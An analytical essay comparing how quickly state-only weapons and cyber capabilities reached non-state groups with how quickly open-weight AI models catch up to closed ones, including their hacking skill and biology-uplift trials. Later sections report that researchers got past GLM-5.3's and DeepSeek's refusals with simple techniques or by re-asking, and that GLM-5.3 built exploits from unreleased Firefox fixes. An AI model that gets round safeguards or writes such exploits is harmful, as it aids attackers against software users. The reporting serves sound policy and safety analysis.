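Michael Horowitz argues that adopting a new way of fighting requires money and *organisational capital*, the capacity to change how a group recruits, trains and plans. His *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* tests the idea on suicide bombing, which is cheap but hard to organise. By one widely cited estimate, the equipment for an attack cost about $150, but the group has to find people willing to die, train them differently and accept losing them.

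In the mid-1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but Osama bin Laden still sent operatives to Hezbollah to study its 1983 suicide bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Al-Qaeda used what they learned against American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatist group ETA did not adopt suicide bombing, although they could easily have afforded it.

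Horowitz then compared 233 groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Younger groups and those linked to al-Qaeda were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. For religiously motivated groups, the estimated chance of adoption was 50 to 60% in the first five years, 27% by year 15 and 15% by year 22.

These ages are misleading. Gilli and Gilli point out in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that Horowitz subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had long since disappeared, so a group that existed only in 1983 counts as 23 years old. The percentages therefore compare religious groups founded in 2001 or later with those founded in 1991 and 1984. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have formed in order to use suicide bombing, or had more examples to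 imitate, and neither explanation has much to do with how bureaucratic a group becomes as it ages.

Horowitz also assumed that every group had reason to want the tactic, so a group that did not want it looks the same in the data as one that could not manage it. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli propose that groups adopt suicide bombing when they face technologically superior enemies, which they measured by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. When they included this measure, Horowitz's age variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor measure of how hard the target is to hit. His objection is fair, but neither side has measured willingness directly. Al-Qaeda's visit to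 Hezbollah is better evidence for Horowitz's theory than the statistics are, because al-Qaeda clearly wanted the tactic and could pay for it, but still went to others to learn it.

According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz's book on national armies applies the two factors once a state has had enough exposure to an innovation. A group can't adopt an exploit it has never heard of, so the theory explains little about the years when a capability is secret.

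### Simple tools and open markets

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism, puts more weight on who develops a technology and for whom. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) contrasts closed innovation, in which governments fund expensive systems and restrict access to them, with open innovation, in which companies sell to the public and buyers find new uses. Nuclear weapons and radar came from closed programmes. Cronin dates the current open period from about 1993, when the United States deliberately opened government-funded information technologies to commercial development.

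Cronin's main precedent is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867. Competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties, and it cost 36 cents a pound in Oregon. Armies found it unsuitable for artillery, but it worked well in small bombs, and the Russian group People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with one in 1881. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports Cronin's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits the idea that the weapon spread with its legal supply. But manufacturers probably also built near mines, railways and cities, so the pattern may partly reflect where people lived.

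The AK-47 rifle fits the theory less well, because it spread mainly through governments. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) recount in *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews of Cronin's book, that the Soviet Union adopted the rifle in 1948 and at first kept it even from its allies. In 1956, newspapers around the world showed a Hungarian insurgent holding one. Nikita Khrushchev then used the rifle to win allies and earn money, and factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making it.

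Like dynamite, the Kalashnikov is cheap, simple and easy to carry. Cronin thinks these are three of ten traits that attract non-state groups to a weapon. Others include being easy to hide, symbolically powerful and adaptable to unexpected uses. She also notes that rebels won 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950, but cautions that the Kalashnikov was not the only reason. Cold War sponsors and the end of the European empires must have helped too.

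One reviewer, Deborah Avant, asked why the book examines these two weapons and not, for example, other small arms. She also objected that almost all the traits on the list make a technology useful to everyone else. This is a serious problem for prediction, because anyone using the list would flag many harmless products. Avant thought the book neglected what the same technologies allow governments to do, too. Another reviewer, Jennifer Spindel, thought the emphasis on jihadists distracted from the broader argument.

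Cronin accepted Spindel's criticism and answered Avant that state abuses were not the book's main subject. She defended her choice of cases by saying that no other firearm had affected political violence as much as the Kalashnikov, which is five to ten times as widespread as the next most common family of rifles, the American M-16. She had also examined why other explosives, such as guncotton and gelignite, did not catch on as dynamite did, but thought that studying them in equal depth would reveal little about how technology reaches non-state groups. That is hard to accept, because if guncotton was just as cheap and easy to carry, those traits do not explain dynamite's success. Only a close study of the explosives that failed to spread could settle whether they do.

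### The support behind an advanced weapon

*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, questions the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. An imitator needs an industry that can design and build an advanced system, and the organisation and infrastructure to use it. *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, also by Gilli and Gilli, concludes that many countries cannot wage drone warfare because the supporting systems are costly and complex, and coordinating many advanced aircraft takes experience. No non-state group is known to have matched the Predator without a state's help, which fits this argument well.

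The theory fits insurgents poorly because they did not need a Predator and found a much simpler aircraft that could do part of its job. The Gillis also argued in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) that drones were vulnerable to rifle shots and off-the-shelf software, so their spread would not have a lasting effect on international stability. Within a year, Iraqi troops at Mosul were firing rifles at quadcopters with little success. Mosul does not refute the argument, which was about relations between states, but it shows the risk of judging a threat by its most advanced version. The Gillis remain doubtful, and *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) describes air warfare as an enduring competition between hiding and finding.

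Max Smeets makes a similar argument about hacking in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022). He divides a cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and considers people the most important. He says commentators pay too much attention to zero-day exploits. When Russian hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in December 2016, for example, they used a known flaw to get past the protective equipment at a substation. More than 40 states have publicly set up military cyber commands, but relatively few have carried out operations meant to disrupt or destroy.

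In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets compares two thefts. Almost anyone can smash the window of a parked car on a dark street and take a handbag. Taking one from a particular moving car at 2 p.m. requires planning, surveillance and a team. Smeets thinks a single hacking course is enough to prepare someone for the digital equivalent of the first theft.

The interviewer objected that WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most destructive attacks on record, relied on tools leaked from the NSA. Smeets agreed that both would probably have done less damage without them. So a powerful exploit can replace much of the organisation for an attacker who does not care whom he hits. Smeets's list of necessary people also includes lawyers, press officers and planners who assess collateral damage, none of whom a criminal gang needs. His framework therefore probably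 overstates the difficulty for criminals, though not for anyone who wants to sabotage a specific factory at a set time.

### The cases side by side

The lags below run from first state use to first hostile use. Where nobody knows when a state first used a capability, the table gives the date of discovery.

| Capability | First state use | Open availability | First hostile use | Lag in years | Main route |
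|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coruna iPhone exploits | February 2025 or earlier | None | End of 2025 | 0.8 or more | Resale (suspected) |
| Windows shortcut exploit | 2008 | July 2010 | July 2010 | 2 | Discovery, then copying |
| Small drone with a bomb | 2012 | 2010–13 (unarmed) | August–October 2016 | About 4 | Market |
| Portable anti-aircraft missile | 1968 | None | March 1973 | 5 | Sponsor |
| EternalBlue exploit | 2012 or earlier | April 2017 | April 2017 | More than 5 | Leak |
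| AK-47 rifle | 1948 | None at first | 1956 | 8 | Probably capture, later state suppliers |
| One-way attack drone | 1994 or earlier | None | 2006 | 12 or more | Sponsor |
| Public-key encryption | 1973 (discovery) | 1991 | 1997 or earlier | 24 or less | Rediscovery, then free software |
| One-metre satellite images | 1963–66 | 1999 (for sale), 2005 (free) | January 2007 | 41–44 | Market |
| Sarin | 1938 (discovery), 1980s (war) | None | June 1994 | 56, or about 10 | Own production |
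| Long-range drone flown by satellite | 2001 | None | None without a state's help | More than 25 | None |
| Biological weapon able to cause mass casualties | 1960s or earlier | None | None known | More than 55 | None |
| Nuclear bomb | 1945 | None | None known | More than 81 | None |

Dynamite is missing from the table because it was never a state-only capability. Terrorists were using it within 14 years of Nobel's patent, but that lag is the time they took to adopt a commercial product. Half of Cronin's historical evidence therefore doesn't show how quickly states lose a monopoly, which is what the table covers.

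Some of the lags have two parts, the time before a capability was openly available and the time from then until it reached non-state groups. Public-key encryption reached criminals at most six years after it was released to the public as a free program, and one-metre images reached militants about seven years after they went on sale. The two exploits that became public reached non-state groups less than two weeks later. In all four cases most of the delay came before the public had access, so a good explanation has to account mainly for that period. Small drones are the exception, because shops were selling quadcopters before any terrorist group had worked out how to arm them.

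### When the price fell

Ten of the thirteen lags have ended, but only three ended with a product that a group could lawfully buy or download. A falling retail price cannot explain the other seven, in which the group got the weapon from a sponsor, took or copied someone else's, or made its own.

Price does help explain the other three lags. The cost of computing held back public-key encryption until shortly before PGP appeared. Militants' first documented use of satellite images came soon after Google began offering the images for free, although companies had been selling them for years. Militants may have cared as much about convenience and anonymity as about money, since nobody has to place an order to use Google Earth.

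Small drones seem to fit a cost curve only if a shop-bought Phantom counts as a cheaper Predator. The price falls by a factor of 1.7 a year between the Predator in 2001 and the Phantom in 2016, but no fixed capability got cheaper at that rate.

Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest counterexample to the view that money is the main barrier. The cult was rich and badly wanted biological and nuclear weapons, but got neither. Money helps a group buy a weapon only if someone is willing to sell it. Groups that never tried a $150 suicide bomb are weaker evidence, because they may not have wanted one.

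Cost seems to matter more once a group has a capability and wants to use it often. For example, a shortage of aircraft still seems to limit JNIM's drone attacks in the Sahel. Hackers working for Russia spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 American election, according to Smeets, and many criminal gangs could afford that. But a US Army training range that Smeets describes in the interview cost around a billion dollars, so a gang could pay for an operation like the Russian one and still be unable to train people as the US Army does.

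### Controls on ideas, goods and materials

A government can keep an idea secret or forbid others to publish it. Pressure not to publish did little to stop the Stanford research or PGP. Secrecy worked better, though it lasted only three to six years for public-key encryption and about 16 for differential cryptanalysis, a codebreaking method. Both secrets ended because outsiders made the same discoveries, without any change in the rules.

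The 16-year secret is the best evidence that controls on ideas can work, but few outsiders were looking for the method. How long a secret lasts probably depends more on how many capable people are working on the problem than on how strict the rules are.

The timing of controls on finished goods fits some lags better than others. It fits best for satellite images, since the first commercial satellite with one-metre resolution reached orbit five and a half years after the United States eased its licensing policy. It does not fit for encryption, because PGP appeared nearly nine years before the United States relaxed its export rules. No rule had to be relaxed for quadcopters, because the Missile Technology Control Regime had never covered anything so small.

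The history of the AK-47 gives some support to the view that controls work when they cover the only supplier. The rifle hardly spread while the Soviet Union restricted it, and became common only after the Soviet government decided to share it. The AK-47, one of Cronin's two main cases, is therefore better evidence for the power of a closed system than for that of open markets. But once allies had factories and Yugoslavia had copied the rifle without permission, Moscow could no longer have stopped the spread by restricting it again.

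Analysts disagree about whether export controls limit the spread of large drones. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* says American sales restrictions at first confined drone strikes to the United States and Israel. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* argues that restrictions do not stop the technology from spreading, because buyers can get comparable foreign models. They probably disagree because they describe different years, and both can be right. Restrictions work while nearly all suppliers agree to them, but once other suppliers sell comparable models, they mostly cost the restrained supplier sales.

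Some makers also keep a degree of control after the sale. Spindel notes that DJI's drones sent location data to the company every time they took off, whereas Nobel had no way of knowing who was using his dynamite. The Islamic State still flew its drones, so this control is a weaker restraint than refusing to sell, but the makers of most of the older weapons in the table did not have it.

Controls on materials have the best record, but almost entirely because of the fissile material in nuclear bombs. It is easier to control because it has few other uses in the form a bomb needs. Explosives are a weaker example. Hammes writes that regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while the United States failed to regulate and had 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934. European policing and politics were changing at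 the same time, so regulation may explain only part of the decline.

The scarcity of uranium helps explain the lag in nuclear weapons, but something other than a shortage of materials must explain why biological weapons are absent from the record of mass-casualty attacks. Drone parts, unlike uranium, are too common in consumer goods to control.

### When makers built the skill into the product

Several lags ended when a manufacturer or programmer did the skilled work in advance. A quadcopter keeps itself level, so its owner does not need to be a pilot. The Strela-2 anti-aircraft missile steers itself towards its target. WhatsApp manages its users' encryption keys, and terrorists began using encryption routinely at about the time such services became common. The criminals who used EternalBlue did not need the skill of the NSA analysts who wrote it.

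Tacit knowledge is the best single explanation for how quickly groups can act once they have access to a capability. It explains less about when they get access, because the Strela-2 missile and the EternalBlue exploit were as easy to use in their first year as in their fifth. Rebels in Guinea-Bissau had to wait for Soviet help to get the missile, and criminals had to wait for the exploit to leak.

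Even a good product takes some skill to use. The Tuareg rebels who attacked Gao airport in 2026 had cheap drones but still needed trained pilots. Suicide bombing involves almost no difficult technology, yet al-Qaeda sent people to Hezbollah to learn how to plan it. But some of that knowledge can spread without a teacher. Horowitz writes that reports of the explosive vest used by Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers inspired similar tactics by Hamas, although Hamas also trained with Hezbollah.

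Sarin is the strongest evidence against tacit knowledge as a general barrier, because Aum's chemists made it without a state sponsor or veterans of a government weapons programme to teach them. Aum failed to make effective biological weapons, even though its wealth, secrecy and leadership were much the same for both efforts. This supports Richard Danzig's view that biology depends more on practical experience than chemistry does, although the cult may simply have put the wrong person in charge of its biological work.

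Nuclear weapons can't provide such a test, because no group is known to have had the material for one. The Gillis' account works better for the Predator, since a group that learned to fly the aircraft would still lack the infrastructure it depends on.

### Civilian demand, sponsors and leaks

Cost, export controls and the skill required often changed together because civilian customers wanted the product. Businesses and private users wanted secure messages, mapping companies wanted satellite images, and photographers wanted camera drones. Their spending funded cheaper products that were easier to use, and gave companies a reason to lobby against restrictions. This kind of demand was present in all three cases where the lag ended with a lawful product. Anti-aircraft missiles and Predator drones have no large consumer market, and neither has ever been sold openly.

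Civilian demand might therefore be the real cause, with lower prices, looser rules and simpler products as its effects. American satellite rules loosened mainly in response to foreign competition, which gives this some support. But governments also restricted products that people wanted, as the United States did with strong encryption in the 1990s.

Civilian demand spreads a dangerous capability quickly when the civilian product is already close to a weapon, as a quadcopter is. It helps a group much less when the market supplies only the raw ingredients and the group still has to do most of the difficult work. Electricity companies have bought enriched uranium for decades, but most reactors use uranium enriched far below the level a bomb needs. Companies and hospitals also spend heavily on biotechnology, but that has not yet given any group a working weapon.

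Sponsors and leaks need a different explanation because neither depends on a market. The lag was five years for the missiles that sponsors supplied and at least twelve for the attack drones, and the difficulty of flying or aiming the weapons does not explain the difference. The date of a leak depends on a thief, a careless employee or an alert antivirus company. We may be able to estimate from cost, controls and skill how long a group would take to develop a capability alone, but not when someone will hand it over.

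### What survives the choice of cases

Thirteen cases are too few to separate this many causes, and they are not all independent. Three are exploits and three are drones, and Hezbollah's long experience with attack drones may have made small ones easier to arm. The lags also depend on the starting date chosen, as the two figures for sarin show.

How researchers choose cases is a bigger problem. Weapons that reached terrorists attract books and investigations, while equipment that stayed with governments gets attention mainly when it is as frightening as a nuclear bomb. The table could also have included attack submarines, stealth aircraft and anti-satellite missiles, which no insurgent group has acquired.

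Suppose states have 100 exclusive capabilities and 20 eventually spread. A researcher who includes all 20 but only four of the other 80 will find that 83% of the list has spread, when the true figure is 20%. The same bias affects conclusions about the causes. If most of the 80 were expensive, high cost would predict slow spread better than it appears to here. If some of them were cheap and simple but nobody wanted them, Cronin's traits would look like weaker predictors of spread.

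Even a longer list of cases would not separate the causes, because the Cold War ended, computers became cheaper, businesses moved online and governments relaxed their rules within a few years of each other in the 1990s. Encryption and satellite images both spread during that period, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened if only one of those things had changed. A fairer test, which no one seems to have run, would list the capabilities that states had in, say, 1970, without regard to what happened later, and then follow each of them.

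Whatever the causes of the delay, in nine of the ten lags that have ended, the group began with something that already worked and that a government, a company or a volunteer programmer had made. Aum's sarin is the only exception. The true proportion may be lower, since these are famous cases and a weapon that a group invents for itself and uses badly rarely becomes famous. Still, the cases make it doubtful that groups usually save up, study and slowly reproduce what a state has done. Cost, export controls and tacit knowledge probably matter most by affecting whether suppliers make a version that outsiders can use and whether that version gets out.

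## Measured lags between leading and widely available AI models

Most of the historical lags ended when a group obtained something that already worked. An *open-weight model* is a finished product of that kind, because anyone can download its trained parameters (its weights) and run it. The most capable AI models are usually *closed*, meaning they stay on the developer's computers and customers pay to send them requests.

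The public can use most closed models from the day they go on sale, but the developers can still block dangerous requests and watch for misuse. They can't do this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long developers can control the use of a new capability.

### Counting back from a score

To measure the lag, researchers test an open-weight model and look for the first closed model that reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day the weights became public. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Sixty-four days earlier, Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same score on an index of many tests.

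| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The lag is therefore shortest on release day. If each model is two months behind at release and releases come six months apart, the lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five.

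The research group Epoch AI averages over the whole cycle. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many *benchmarks*, or standard tests, into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this scale.

Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. In October 2025, it reported that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

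Epoch's test for "clearly better" is lenient toward open-weight models. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open-weight model counts as caught up if it scores higher than the leading model at least 5% of the time. If Epoch simply required a higher score, the lag for 2026 would be six months.

The choice matters because closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can make a large difference to the measured lag. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored just below that eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed it five months earlier with 153.5. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have been eight months behind by a simple count, instead of about five. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 includes both closed models' scores.

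The best open-weight models are too big for a home computer, so most people who want to run one have to rent a server. Smaller open-weight models can run on one top-of-the-line gaming graphics card, without an account with any provider. In August 2025, when such a card cost less than $2,500, Epoch AI found that these smaller models matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the widest gap at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and more recent gaps at 2 to 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The two dates are only a month apart, so one strong release can sharply narrow even a record gap, and any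 trend depends heavily on its starting date.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. The report also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months (5.5/3.9 − 1) every month and would be gone in less than a year. That seems unlikely, and Epoch's average lag rose slightly between its two reports. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the data it used are public.

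### Why the figures can mislead

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, for example by training it on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. Epoch thinks its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason.

Small models seem especially prone to the problem. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which put it about 11 months behind the leading closed models in Epoch's data. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, it scored 52% and was about 17 months behind. Tuning could explain the difference, but a small model may also have less room for the general knowledge the broader exam requires.

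The figures also leave out models that a laboratory has built but not released. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached a given score privately before they sold a model that achieved it. If so, the measured lag understates the time between when a capability first exists and when anyone can download it.

Dangerous skills can spread faster than the average lag suggests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months. At hacking, the skill that worried governments most, it performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026, a lag of only four months.

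A measured lag can also overstate the real one if testers don't get the best out of an open-weight model. Most comparisons test the model as released, but users can train it further and build tools around it for a specific task. Governments also usually switch off closed models' safeguards when they compare hacking skills. A criminal can't do that, so an open-weight model that complies may be more useful to them than a better closed model that refuses.

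### Hacking, from a restricted release to open weights

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons. They were most concerned that it could turn software flaws into the parts of an exploit and combine those parts into a complete attack.

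Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark based on flaws in real software, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* lists the participants as large technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation and 40 groups that build or maintain critical software. By September they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues,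 2026), a post by Anthropic's researchers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

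The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50. For anyone who needs only that level of skill, the price fell about 45-fold in five months, though some of the difference may be profit margin.

AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of how soon open-weight models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made. At first they seemed far from matching it. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of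 the flaws on average.

The next release, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 83.1% on CyberGym |
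| June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone | 24% on ExploitBench |
| July | Kimi K3 | Anyone | 32% on ExploitBench |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone | 84.5% on CyberGym, 54.4% on ExploitBench |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone | 81% on a test that Moonshot reported |

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports the GLM-5.3 scores and an 83.8% score on CyberGym for Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model. Measured by CyberGym, defenders had a head start of four to five months.

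Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 has not caught up. The three CyberGym scores may be within two points of each other because the benchmark has little room left to separate the best models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag using Epoch's combined hacking index. If that lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, it reaches January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model.

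An attacker needs only a model that can write a working exploit, even if it is weaker than Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, it could work out the flaw and build an attack that ran when someone merely opened a web page. The ability to build exploits automatically had spread within five months, even though the best closed models were still ahead.

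Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. People who run their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, and report that the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. It is less surprising that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak, because AISI also got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again.

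Moonshot tried to remove hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company took material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone who has downloaded the weights could also try to train the model on the missing material.

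### What sets the lag

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency grows sixfold each year, so the computing power needed for a given result falls to a sixth. The formula for a falling price therefore also works for computing power. A developer with 1/r of the leader's computing power can match a given result after ln(r)/ln(6) years, which is about 4.6 months with half the leader's computing power and about 15 months with a tenth.

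The best open-weight models have caught up faster than this. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as many, to train GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At sixfold a year, efficiency gains alone would take 16 months to make up the difference. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the ECI. Tuning to benchmarks may account for some of the speed. Followers also have an advantage because they don't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments.

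Another way to save computing is *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek used outputs from R1 to train a much smaller model made by Alibaba. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, while Alibaba's version from four months earlier had scored 47%. R1 was DeepSeek's own model, but anyone who can buy enough answers from a closed model can try the same thing, even if the terms of service forbid it.

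Keeping a model off the market should make distillation harder, since outsiders can't collect its outputs. That may be one reason GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview on the broader measures, although nobody has shown this. Some advantages may also be impossible to copy from a model's outputs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which the makers of downloadable models mostly do not receive.

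Theft could end a lag almost at once, as the leak did for EternalBlue. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them publicly. LLaMA was not among the most capable models of its time. Meta had also shared it with many people, so a laboratory that shares its weights with nobody should be harder to steal from. A thief who kept stolen weights private would shorten the lag for one group, but the published estimates would not change because they count only models that researchers can test.

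The US government tries to lengthen the lag for Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips. Many of these developers had used such chips in data centres abroad, without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

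Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Going from six months between releases to twelve would add three months to the average lag and six to the peak, even if each new model were as close to the leaders at release as before.

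The rule would have less effect on what attackers can get, because they need far fewer chips to run a model than Moonshot needs to train one. They can also use models from other countries. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models on Raschka's measure, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Even if nobody had been able to download a Chinese model that day, the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

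## Experiments and incident reports on AI misuse

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 has a model that can build working exploits, but may still be unable to break into a particular company and profit from it. In the historical cases, getting a weapon and learning to use it well were separate steps, as Hezbollah's failed drone attacks in 2006 showed.

Researchers can test whether AI users face the same gap by giving people a difficult task, letting only some of them use a model, and comparing the results. *Uplift* is how much better people perform with AI than with the tools they already had. These experiments can show whether AI caused an improvement, but the participants are volunteers rather than real attackers. Incident reports from AI companies and governments describe how real attackers use AI, though they seldom show what those people could have done without it.

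### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested how much AI helps novices with biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) gave novices questions and programming problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) had them work in a laboratory, so only this second trial tested tacit knowledge.

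| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Task | Eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
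| 95% interval for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The first result is large, but much of it depends on ten participants without a science background, who answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long problem each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

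With AI, the novices beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so some participants would have done better by copying the model's answers. The trial therefore mainly measured whether novices can get good answers out of a model, and is weaker evidence of what they learned. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

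The laboratory trial used a harmless virus, and its three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had safety training but no teacher, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. By the same statistical test, the AI group would have needed about 13 successes to do significantly better than the other group's five. The result is therefore compatible with AI having no effect, lowering the success rate somewhat or doubling it.

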